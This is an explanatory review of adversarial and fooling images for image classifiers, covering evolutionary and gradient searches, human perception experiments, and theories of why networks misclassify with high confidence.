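In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied a defence that gives every class a dummy partner. The designers train the network to label a perturbed cat "dummy cat", and then count that answer as "cat". AutoAttack works by raising any other output above "cat", so it tends to push the image into "dummy cat", which still counts as correct. Yu and colleagues wrote an attack that lowers both outputs together. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, it reduced the accuracy of one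 leading defence of this type to 29.52%, compared with 58.61% under AutoAttack.

### Evolving one image per class

The best-known fooling images came from a search that used no gradients. Nguyen and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites, which keeps an archive of the best image found so far for each class. After filling the archive with starting images, the algorithm repeats a short cycle:

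1. Pick an image from the archive at random and copy it.
2. Change the copy at random.
3. Run the copy through the network to get a probability for every class.
4. Wherever the copy scores higher than a class's current best image, put the copy in its place.

An altered image can therefore become the archive's entry for a class it was not altered to match. The ImageNet archive has 1,000 places, one for each class, and a single run of the search fills them all.

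The results depend heavily on how the algorithm stores an image, because this determines what a random change can do. The direct encoding stores each pixel value separately and starts from random noise. Each value has a 10% chance of changing at first, and this chance halves every 1,000 generations. Pixels change independently of their neighbours, so the images continue to look like static.

The second encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. The algorithm changes this network instead of the pixels. Each unit applies a simple function, such as a sine wave or a bell curve. A bell curve applied to the horizontal coordinate makes the left and right halves of the picture mirror each other, while a sine wave applied to the vertical coordinate makes a pattern repeat from top to bottom. The networks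 start with no hidden units and add them as the search goes on, so the search produces simple patterns first.

CPPNs can also draw recognisable things. On the website Picbreeder, people had used them to breed pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. AlexNet's top label for such a picture was often related to the name its creator had given it. This gave Nguyen and colleagues some reason to expect recognisable pictures from their own search.

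On MNIST, the median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations with either encoding. The encodings gave very different results for AlexNet on ImageNet:

| Encoding | Generations | Median confidence across the 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

For comparison, AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, and 86.7% on those it labelled correctly. A typical CPPN image thus got about the same confidence as a correctly labelled photograph, so no confidence threshold could separate CPPN images from photographs without rejecting a large share of the photographs.

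The search did worst on cats and dogs, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest two explanations. ImageNet has many breeds and therefore many training pictures of these animals, so the network may have learned them better. Alternatively, an image that raises the score for one breed may also raise the scores for similar breeds, and the softmax then divides the probability among them. If the second explanation is right, having many similar classes would partly protect against high-confidence fooling, even if the network had not learned to recognise dogs any better.

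### Gradient ascent from a nearly blank image

Nguyen and colleagues also made fooling images with gradients. They started from the average of all the ImageNet pictures, which shows no object, and added noise with a standard deviation of 1/255. They then repeatedly adjusted the pixels in the direction that raised the probability of a chosen class, until it reached 99.99%. Most of the final images were unrecognisable. Different starting noise led to different images, so a network has many such images for each class.

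Small restrictions on the search made the images easier to recognise but lowered the classifier's confidence. When the researchers also moved the image slightly towards the average at each step, the mean confidence fell to about 98.6%. With a smaller step size and more blurring, some of the images were clearer, but many classes never reached 99% confidence.

### Do fooling images work on other networks?

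Fooling images can transfer between networks, as adversarial examples do. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with CPPN images. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images evolved on one of them. For two MNIST networks, the figure was 46.0%. Both networks in a pair were at least 99% confident in the same label for only 27.3% of the MNIST images and 6.1% of the ImageNet images.

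The rate was lower between networks of different designs. AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet did so for 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet. With 1,000 classes, unrelated guesses would agree about 0.1% of the time, so the two networks clearly respond to some of the same patterns. Later methods raise the rate with techniques first developed for adversarial examples, such as randomly resizing the image before each gradient step.

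Nguyen and colleagues then evolved images against three networks at once (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet), scoring each image by the networks' average confidence. After 4,000 generations, the average was at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes, and the median across all classes was 65.2%. An average of 90% requires all three networks to be at least 70% confident. However, CaffeNet is only a slight variation on AlexNet, so this is a weaker test than one with three distinct designs.

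Combining networks did not stop small perturbations either. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random seeds. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of digits perturbed to mislead all twelve networks, and 87.9% of digits perturbed to mislead only one.

### Is a long search necessary?

Goodfellow and colleagues thought evolutionary search was "overkill", except perhaps on ImageNet. Their MNIST maxout network misread 98.35% of plain noise images without any search. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misread 93.4% of 1,000 noise images, with an average confidence of 84.4%. Even a softmax classifier with no hidden layers misread 59.8% of the MNIST noise images.

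The researchers drew each pixel value of the MNIST noise from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whereas the digits in their other tests had pixel values from 0 to 1. On that scale, only about a third of the noise values would fall within the range of a real picture. An attacker who has to submit an ordinary image file could not use such noise unchanged, so the 98.35% figure is better evidence of how the network behaves far from its training data than of the risk from a noisy photograph.

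Plain noise also gives the attacker no choice of label. Of the noise images that the MNIST network misread, 45.3% came out as 5 and none as 8. On CIFAR-10, 49.7% came out as frogs, and none as aeroplanes, cars, horses, ships or trucks. To get a chosen class i, Goodfellow and colleagues added one gradient step to a noise image x:

x + ε∇ₓ p(y = i | x)

where p(y = i | x) is the probability that the network gives to class i. On CIFAR-10 this worked 75.3% of the time on average across the ten classes. It always worked for frogs, and also for trucks, which plain noise had never produced. Aeroplanes were the hardest class at 24.7%, but an attacker can draw new noise and try again, and would need about four attempts on average.

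Despite these results, the longer searches are still useful. The aeroplane test counted an image as a success if the network was at least 50% confident, while Nguyen and colleagues were looking for 99% or more. Goodfellow and colleagues also expected their one-step method to succeed less often with more classes, since a step towards one class may raise the score of another. Their results do show that the elaborate patterns in the CPPN images came from the encoding, and that a network will also accept much plainer images.

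### Are newer networks still fooled?

*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) found that evolutionary search could produce fooling examples for two widely used newer designs. It repeated both evolutionary searches on AlexNet and ran them on ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer from 2020. It used the original search lengths first, then allowed up to 50,000 queries per class, where a query is one image run through the network.

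They also tried a much simpler search of their own, called SPOOF. It starts from a black image, picks one colour value of one pixel at random, and gives it a random new value. It keeps the change if the network's confidence in the target class rises, and otherwise undoes it. The table gives the median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Search | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
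|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct encoding, original length | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Direct encoding, extended | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| CPPN, original length | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| CPPN, extended | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

The AlexNet figures at the original lengths are close to those from 2014. But in the extended runs, with 50,000 queries, static fooled AlexNet as well as CPPN patterns did. The 2014 median of 21.59% therefore mostly reflected a search that ended too early, rather than any real resistance to static.

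ViT-B/16 was the newest of the three and the easiest to fool with static or with SPOOF. SPOOF brought its median confidence to 95% after about 13,700 queries. The final SPOOF images were still almost entirely black, because the search had changed only 1.25% of the image for ResNet-50 and 3.62% for ViT-B/16. Median confidence can be high even when SPOOF fails on some classes, and the mean was only 75.42% for AlexNet and 79.53% for ResNet-50. For ViT-B/16 the mean was 99.41%, so few of its classes can have been exceptions.

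Better accuracy on photographs hasn't removed the weakness. Three networks are too few to show that transformers in general are easier to fool than convolutional networks, since ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 differ in more than their basic design.

### One routine for both kinds

Although the two kinds of input look so different, the same short program can make either of them. It resembles PGD, except that it climbs towards a chosen class c instead of away from the right one:

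```
search(start, c, low, high):
    x = start
    repeat n times:
        g = gradient of log p_c(x) with respect to the pixels
        x = x + step * sign(g)
        x = clip(x, low, high)    # stay within the budget
        x = clip(x, 0, 1)         # stay a valid image
    return x

adversarial example:  search(photo, c, photo - eps, photo + eps)
fooling example:      search(noise, c, 0, 1)
```

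Both calls compute the gradient and update the image in the same way, and differ only in the starting image and the limits. With a single step, the first call is a version of the fast gradient sign method aimed at a chosen class, and the second is close to Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step method that starts from noise.

The starting point affects the result more than the constraint does. If an attacker starts from a photograph and removes the budget, the search will usually reach class c while the photograph is still easy to recognise, because adversarial examples lie so close to real pictures. To get an image that means nothing to people, the attacker has to start from an image that already means nothing to them. An attacker who starts from a bedroom photograph with a small budget, and chooses "dog" as class c for an animal classifier, gets an OOD adversarial example, an out-of-distribution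 input perturbed until the classifier confidently accepts it.

If the perturbation budget is very large, an attacker can erase the content of the picture. Mądry and colleagues point out that if every pixel can change by more than half its range, the attacker can turn any image into uniform grey. No classifier could then recover the original label, so the result is no longer an adversarial example in the narrow sense.

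Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, ran both versions of the search against CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. They looked for a single image that matched the titles of ten famous paintings. The paintings scored about 0.3 with their own titles. A search from a random image reached about 0.54 with all ten titles, and PGD from an existing picture reached about 0.46. PGD worked only when they allowed larger changes than is usual for adversarial examples. Tiny changes can work against ordinary classifiers because changing one label is much easier than matching ten unrelated titles.

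Both kinds of input can also be made without gradients. SPOOF and Square Attack both try random changes and keep those that help. SPOOF starts from a blank image and can change it by any amount, while Square Attack starts from a real image and keeps its changes within a set limit. A defence that only makes gradients useless therefore won't stop either kind of attack for long.

Testing is much less developed for fooling examples. They have no equivalent of AutoAttack, and Gupta and colleagues had to introduce their own measure of success, the share of target classes for which an attack fools the classifier within a fixed number of queries. Two defences may therefore be tested on fooling images from searches of very different strength, which can greatly affect the results. Against AlexNet, for example, the same static search gave a median confidence of 26% or nearly 100%, depending on how long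 it ran.

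## Are fooling examples meaningless to people?

An input counts as an adversarial example only if people would still give it the original label, and as a fooling example only if they recognise nothing in it.

Nguyen and colleagues doubted the second condition themselves. They saw that many of their patterned images, the ones evolved with CPPNs, contain something of the target class. The "baseball" has red stitches on white, the "remote control" has rows of buttons, and the "starfish" combines orange with a watery blue. They thought nobody would guess these labels unaided, but that a viewer who knows the label can often begin to see why the network chose it. They explained that the search only has to produce features that set a class apart from the others, not a whole object. Even the static, they allowed, might sometimes show a feature of its class to someone who knew what to look for.

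### Guessing the machine's label

The psychologists Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone tested this in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They told people that a machine had labelled some pictures, sometimes with surprising results, and asked them to guess the labels. In one version they instead asked "What is this?" and offered the same list of labels. Each test had 200 participants, except the last, which had 400.

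The table shows two ways of scoring the results. Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance. Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers later used the same data to work out the average agreement, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

| Images and task | Choices | Chance | Average agreement | Participants above chance |
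|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN images: network's label or a random one | 2 | 50% | 74.2% | 98% |
| CPPN images: network's first or second choice | 2 | 50% | 61.6% | 91% |
| CPPN images: guess the network's label | 48 | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% |
| CPPN images: "What is this?" | 48 | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% |
| Static: find the image that fits a label | 8 | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% |
| Perturbed digits: guess the wrong digit | 9 | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% |
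| Photographs with a patch of noise in one corner | 2 | 50% | 73.5% | 87% |
| 3D objects with a misleading texture | 2 | 50% | 59.6% | 83% |

The last column greatly overstates the agreement. With 48 images and 48 labels, blind guessing produces one match on average, so a participant with two matches and 46 misses counted as agreeing with the network. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of participants guessing blindly would have counted as agreeing. None of the 335 people in the two tests with 48 labels matched the network on even half the images.

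Still, the average was above chance in every test. Zhou and Firestone did not conclude that people had recognised the objects. They thought people probably could not easily have named the target class without some idea of the options. They suggested that the images resemble their labels in the way a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. A classifier that must pick a label from its list cannot indicate this difference. Zhou and Firestone also doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda, even with only two labels to choose from.

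### What are people guessing from?

Dujmović and colleagues examined the 48 CPPN images individually and found that people agreed with the network at or below chance on 21 of them. A few of the images, such as the "chainlink fence", showed the object itself. Others had a colour or shape that would fit many classes. When people chose among all 48 labels, the network's label was on average the ninth or tenth most popular choice.

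This suggested that people were using colours and shapes to rule out unlikely labels. The researchers tested the idea with ten of the images and four labels for each. When the other three labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the other three also fitted the picture, this fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, the network labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives that fitted were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network had been more than 99% confident in its labels with all 1,000 available.

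Agreement also depended on which image was shown. For each of the same ten classes, the researchers compared the evolved image that people found most like the class with the one they found least like it. Agreement was well above chance for the most similar images and below chance for the least similar, although the network was equally confident about both.

Results for static were mixed. People did better than chance on the eight evolved images in the table, and Zhou and Firestone noted that a close look often reveals a small object near the centre. Dujmović and colleagues made new static by following the gradient from random pixels until AlexNet or ResNet-18 was more than 99% confident. They showed people three of these images at a time, next to real photographs of the target class, and asked which one contained the object. People did no better than chance overall, or on any single image.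 They also did no better than chance on the evolved static that a network had labelled as handwritten digits.

The last experiment used 20 evolved images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. If these images contained real traces of their classes, people should have found them easier to match to the networks' labels. To find competing labels, the researchers asked 20 people to suggest names for each image, then picked similar ImageNet classes. Other participants chose the network's label slightly less often than chance. Two networks agreed on a label more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time. The researchers had removed images that plainly showed the class, which will have lowered the agreement somewhat.

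Zhou and Firestone's basic finding still holds, since many CPPN images do contain visible hints of their labels, but the hints are too weak to identify the class. If people find "lighter" or "table lamp" about as fitting as "volcano", the network's 99% confidence in "volcano" is unjustified, and the image is still a fooling example.

### Images that match a photograph inside the network

A search for a fooling example raises a single output. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) set a stricter target in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They chose a natural image and a layer of a network, then adjusted an image of random noise until it produced nearly the same values at that layer as the natural image. They called the result a model metamer. Because every later layer works only from those values, the network also gives the metamer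 the same label as the natural image.

People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They could recognise those made from early layers, which still looked much like the original. Their accuracy fell close to chance on metamers from the last layers of ten standard image networks, and many of these images looked like noise. Other networks usually failed to recognise them too. A detector that reads only the matched layer or later ones would struggle to tell this noise from a real photograph, because it receives almost the same numbers from both.

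Adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed images with their original labels, made the metamers easier to recognise, but training with random noise of the same size did not. Even so, people never recognised the late-layer metamers as well as natural images, and choosing from only 16 categories inflated their scores. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between a network's resistance to perturbations and how recognisable its metamers were.

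In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with images that do show something. They searched for pictures on which two adversarially trained classifiers disagreed, using only pictures that the image generator BigGAN could produce, because earlier searches had changed pixels directly and often ended in unrecognisable images. Sixty people then chose between the two classifiers' labels for 1,008 pictures, with no time limit.

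None of the four classifiers matched people's choices clearly better than the others, even though people largely agreed among themselves. Each matched about half the time, between 48.6% and 51.3%. The average had to be 50%, because the two classifiers being compared always gave different answers and each choice matched exactly one of them. The researchers also tested 17 robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

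### Do small perturbations change what people see?

Researchers have also tested the assumption behind adversarial examples, that a small change to an image doesn't change its correct label. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) added a layer to each of ten networks to blur images roughly as the eye does, then made perturbations that misled all ten at once. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 out of 255, enough to be visible. They showed 38 people each picture for about 63 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

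People made more mistakes on the perturbed pictures than on pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down, so the extra errors did not come only from poorer image quality. In another test, the picture belonged to neither of the classes people could choose. For example, they might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". More than half the time, they chose the class the picture had been perturbed towards. When people could look for as long as they liked, the perturbations generally did not change the class they saw.

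Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found a weaker effect that did not depend on brief viewing. They showed people two copies of the same photograph, for example of an omelette, with one copy perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and asked which looked more like a cat. With changes of at most 2 of the 255 steps, people picked the copy perturbed towards the class they were asked about 52% of the time. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. The perturbations do influence people, but even at 16 steps people made few mistakes when naming a single perturbed picture.

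The effect on people depends greatly on the type of network used to make the perturbation. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, using nine animal categories and an L2 budget of 30. Perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With perturbations from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When these perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Each picture appeared for 0.2 seconds, but viewing times of up to 0.8 seconds made little difference. *L-WISE*, a 2024 follow-up, instead used small perturbations to strengthen the correct category and help people learn to recognise it.

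A budget of 30 is large. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in these pictures, it lets each value change by about 20 of the 255 steps. But similar problems can arise at the budgets researchers use to test defences. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a successful attack, within the standard limit of 8 steps, that changed a picture of a house so that the classifier labelled it a road and nearly everyone who looked at it saw a road too.

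*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined 2,629 perturbed CIFAR-10 images that a leading robust classifier had got wrong. Using judgements from people and the language model GPT-4, the researchers decided that 727 of them (28%) were invalid because the attack had hidden the original object or added a convincing piece of another. A classifier that gave all of these invalid images their original labels would score higher on the benchmark but agree less with people.

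Copying the original label is therefore safest when the target is an ordinary network, because changes that people can't see are enough to fool it. It is least safe when the target has one of the strongest defences, because the perturbations that still fool it are more likely to change what people see.

### What should "unrecognisable" mean?

These experiments used several tests of recognition, and the choice of test can decide whether an image counts as a fooling example. A forced choice between labels is good at detecting faint hints of a class, but it does not let people say that they see nothing, which is the right answer for a fooling example. A classifier without a reject option has the same limitation.

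In a 2026 pilot study, Borji showed people heavily altered CIFAR-10 images that a network still labelled correctly, and gave them a "cannot tell" button. As the changes grew, people's accuracy fell from 85% on clean images to 8%, while the network's stayed at 100%. At the largest change, people pressed the button on 83% of trials. The study had only five participants and 12 answers at the largest change, so the exact figures mean little, but the button let people report that they could not recognise an image, where a forced choice would have made them guess.

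Another approach is to ask whether people notice anything wrong. *IAP* (2025) tested an attack that changes only one patch of a picture. Its 28 participants, who all had a background in machine learning, saw clean and altered versions side by side and had to pick the altered one. They spotted the new attack 4.2% of the time and an older one 94.5% of the time. This test is useful for an attacker who has to avoid attention, but it does not measure whether people can recognise what a picture shows. They can still recognise a picture with a well-hidden patch, while static is unrecognisable and obviously odd.

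Free naming best fits the threat model for fooling examples. People should see the image without a list of labels, have unlimited time, and be able to answer "nothing". The image is unrecognisable if few of them name the network's class or anything close to it. A forced choice between that class and other labels that fit the image equally well can then show whether any hint of the class remains. Whether the image looks suspicious is a separate question, which matters when staff are watching an entrance but not when a thief is alone with a stolen phone.

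## Do both weaknesses have the same cause?

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute both weaknesses to the way a network adds up evidence. In the simplest classifier, the score is the sum of each input value times its weight. The fast gradient sign method changes every input by ε against the sign of its weight, so with n inputs and weights of average size m, the score falls by εmn. The limit ε applies to each input separately and stays the same as n grows, so many changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score.

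One example is a classifier with two classes and 1,000 inputs, whose weights are all +0.1 or −0.1. A score of s gives the first class a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). This is the two-class softmax when s is the first class's score minus the second's.

| Input | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A real input | +2 | 88% for the first class |
| The same input, every value moved 0.05 against its weight | −3 | 95% for the second class |
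| The same input, every value moved 0.05 up or down at random | Usually 1.8 to 2.2 | 86% to 90% for the first class |
| Gaussian noise, one standard deviation out | +3.2 or −3.2 | 96% for one of the classes |

Both failures occur because the score is a sum that can grow without limit. The attacker's 1,000 changes all move the score in the same direction, for a total of 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so random noise on a photograph does little harm. Inputs made entirely of noise, with a standard deviation of 1 per value, have scores with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √1,000, or about 3.2. The classifier gives roughly a third of these inputs at least 96% confidence, and just over half get more than the real input's 88%.

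Deep networks are more complicated than this, but designers build them largely from linear parts because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues took a handwritten 4 and changed it steadily in the direction given by the fast gradient sign method. A maxout network's scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong labels held over a wide range of ε. Further along the same line, the scores became extreme and the images became unrecognisable, so the line led from a real digit through adversarial examples to fooling examples.

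The networks' mistakes are also consistent with this explanation. When a maxout network and a purely linear classifier both misclassified a digit that had been perturbed to mislead the maxout network, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

### Confidence far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves the second half of this explanation for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units stay on, the network is a linear function plus a constant. There are finitely many on-off patterns, so the input space splits into finitely many flat-sided regions. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

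According to the theorem, multiplying almost any input x by a large enough number α brings the network's confidence as close to 1 as one likes. The proof has four steps:

1. Follow the points αx outwards as α grows. This line cannot leave a region and return, because convexity would put the stretch in between inside the region as well. With finitely many regions, the line must at some point enter one that it never leaves.
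2. In that last region, the score for class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed.
3. One class has the largest value of vₖ · x. Ties are possible only for a negligible set of inputs, provided that no two classes share the same vₖ.
4. The lead of that class grows in proportion to α, while the constants aₖ stay the same. The softmax turns an ever larger lead into a probability that approaches 1.

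Suppose that one class's score starts 1 below its only rival's and gains 0.5 on it for each unit of α. The class's probability is 38% at α = 1, 98% at α = 10 and 99.99% at α = 20. Rejecting low-confidence predictions cannot catch inputs with a large enough α, and neither can dividing all the scores by a constant.

Pixels have a maximum value, so nobody can scale a picture without limit. Hein and colleagues raise this objection themselves and answer it with an experiment. They scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then clipped the values back to the valid range and checked whether confidence was still above 95%.

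| Training data | Median scaling needed | Still above 95% after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN house numbers | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The clipped images are valid, but they are unusual noise. Scaling by 8.1 pushes every value above about 0.12 to the maximum, so the picture is mostly white with scattered specks. The theorem also matters less in practice, because a remedy is possible when images are bounded. After Hein and colleagues trained an MNIST network to give low confidence on noise, the median scaling needed rose to 3 × 10¹⁵, and the network's confidence did not exceed 95% on any clipped image.

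The theorem also doesn't apply to vision transformers, which are not piecewise linear. Yet evolved static fooled ViT-B/16 more easily than AlexNet or ResNet-50. Unlimited linear growth is therefore enough to cause fooling, but it can't be the only cause.

### What happens without the linearity?

A radial basis function (RBF) network responds only near known points. In the version that Hein and colleagues analysed, the score for class k is

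fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

where the xₗ are the training inputs, γ sets how quickly the response fades, and the αₖₗ are learned weights. Far from every training input, all the scores approach zero and the softmax approaches an even split. Hein and colleagues proved that each of the K classes gets a probability within δ of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training input is at least

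(1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kδ))

where A measures how much the classes' weights differ. With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, every class gets between 9% and 11% beyond a distance of about 2.64.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested a shallow RBF network on the same digits and noise as their other models. It made no errors on the noise, but it misclassified 55.4% of digits perturbed by the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25. Its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. An average that low means the outputs did not have to sum to one, since the largest of ten softmax probabilities is at least 10%. The drop in confidence was large enough that it could be used to detect the attack and reject the input, but classifying the digit correctly would be better, since people can still read it.

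The wrong labels are unsurprising, because changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 can move a digit an L2 distance of 7, while the 4 and 9 that Goodfellow measured were only 2.83 apart. A classifier that relies on pixel distance is unlikely to recover the label from that far away. The RBF units that kept confidence low also tolerate little variation in their inputs, so they generalise poorly. The deeper networks of this general type that resisted perturbation had high error even on their training data.

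### Dividing up all of space

Nguyen and colleagues explain fooling images through the difference between discriminative and generative models. A discriminative model learns p(y|X), the probability of a label y given an image X. It learns boundaries between classes, and these divide up the whole of image space, including the vast parts where no training image lies. The region assigned to "lion" can be far larger than the region that real lions occupy, and an image in it that is far from any boundary can get very high confidence. In *Fitted Learning*, Kardan and Stanley (2016) likewise argue that ordinary networks draw good borders between classes but fail to confine each class to the area around its examples.

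A generative model learns the joint probability p(y, X), which can also be used to calculate p(X), how likely the image is to occur. A classifier could then discount its label whenever p(X) was low. Nguyen and colleagues could not test this on ImageNet because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to such large images.

One of their smaller experiments connects this account with the linear one. Many of the images evolved with CPPNs repeat a single motif. When the researchers erased some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly. The extra copies had been adding to the score, even though a real object would rarely repeat the motif so many times.

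This account explains fooling examples much more directly than small perturbations, because it shows why a class extends into empty space but not why its boundary should run so close to a real photograph. Suppose that real inputs to the 1,000-input classifier matched its weights more strongly and scored +20 or −20 instead of about 2. An attacker's change of 0.05 per input would still move the score by 5, from +20 to +15, but the label would stay the same with almost total confidence. Noise would score exactly as before, so a third of noise inputs would still be classified with at least 96% confidence. An attacker free to choose any input could set each value to +1 or −1 to match the sign of its weight and score 100. This classifier would therefore withstand the small perturbation but remain vulnerable to fooling examples, the opposite of the RBF network.

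Knowing p(X) may not help much with small perturbations either, and Goodfellow and colleagues found that one generative model misread 97.5% of perturbed digits.

### Why do boundaries run so close to real images?

The stronger-matching classifier also illustrates the main objection to the linear explanation. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that extra inputs increase the effect of a perturbation and the score of the original image in the same proportion. To test this, they enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, over 50 times as many inputs. The perturbations needed to mislead a linear classifier looked just as strong as before. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) found that real data violate key assumptions of the theories that attribute adversarial examples to high dimension,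 and concluded that dimension alone may not explain them.

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random pixels, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half, and the only way to change the classifier's answer was to lighten or darken the right half until people would change their answer too.

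They argue that adversarial examples arise when the boundary lies close to the data, which can happen if the boundary tilts. In their example, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction, which separates the classes, and one millionth in a second. Tilting the boundary towards the second direction, from 9 to 81 degrees, changes the label of only 0.2% of the data, because almost no data lie between the old and new boundaries. But a point 1 unit from the centre in the first direction is now 0.16 units from the boundary instead of 0.99, so an attacker needs a change only about a sixth as large.

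This shows that a bad boundary can be accurate, but doesn't explain why training would produce one. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) gives one reason. Each training step changes a first-layer weight vector by some combination of the training inputs. If those inputs all lie in a flat subspace, training can't change the part of the weights perpendicular to it, so that part keeps its random starting values. This doesn't affect real inputs, which have no component in those directions, but an attacker can add one. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a small perturbation perpendicular to the subspace changes the network's label, and that the same perturbation works on many inputs. Starting with smaller weights, or penalising large ones during training, makes the network more resistant.

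Real pictures only roughly fit this assumption. In CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 directions hold 90% of the variance, but the others still hold the remaining 10%. Discarding unused directions before training doesn't make networks robust in practice, which suggests that they are not the whole problem. In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) suggest that some low-variance directions are useful but slow to learn. In their example, wing length varies a lot and separates most birds from insects, but a large insect can have longer wings than a hummingbird, so the classifier also needs to check for a beak. Gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the high-variance feature, so it learns the low-variance one slowly. Training then usually stops while the boundary is accurate but still too close to the data. Haldar and colleagues prove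 this for two simple linear models. In their experiments, longer training and optimisers that use the curvature of the loss also made neural networks considerably more robust, without adversarial training.

Recent theory supports the same conclusion. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) explains that a network's response to off-manifold changes can, in principle, be altered without changing its outputs on real data. In trained networks, however, that response turned out to be highly informative rather than arbitrary, so leftover random weights are unlikely to be the full explanation.

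### Faint signals that people do not use

In another account, the perturbation is genuine evidence. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019, as summarised in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026), that ordinary training encourages a network to rely on features that predict the label well but that people do not notice and a small perturbation can reverse. The first version of the 1,000-input classifier behaves like this. Each input contributes an average of only 0.002 to the score of +2, too little for anybody to see, but together the inputs identify the class. An attacker replaces these faint signals with equally faint ones for the other class.

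This explanation differs from boundary tilting in how a remedy would affect accuracy. Correcting a needless tilt does not reduce accuracy, but a network that gives up predictive features should lose some. Both causes can be present at once. Tanay and Griffin distinguish adversarial examples that affect even the most accurate linear classifier from those that appear only when its boundary tilts further than accuracy requires. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that the features interfere with one another.

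Measurements of real decision boundaries rule out Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial examples might be scattered through image space like the rational numbers among the reals, extremely rare but with one close to every image. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) started from 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, and for an ordinary network even the fiftieth perturbation was not yet noticeable. Random directions between these 50 usually met the boundary at similar distances, although the researchers had to leave out those where it lay beyond the valid pixel range, up to 60% of them.

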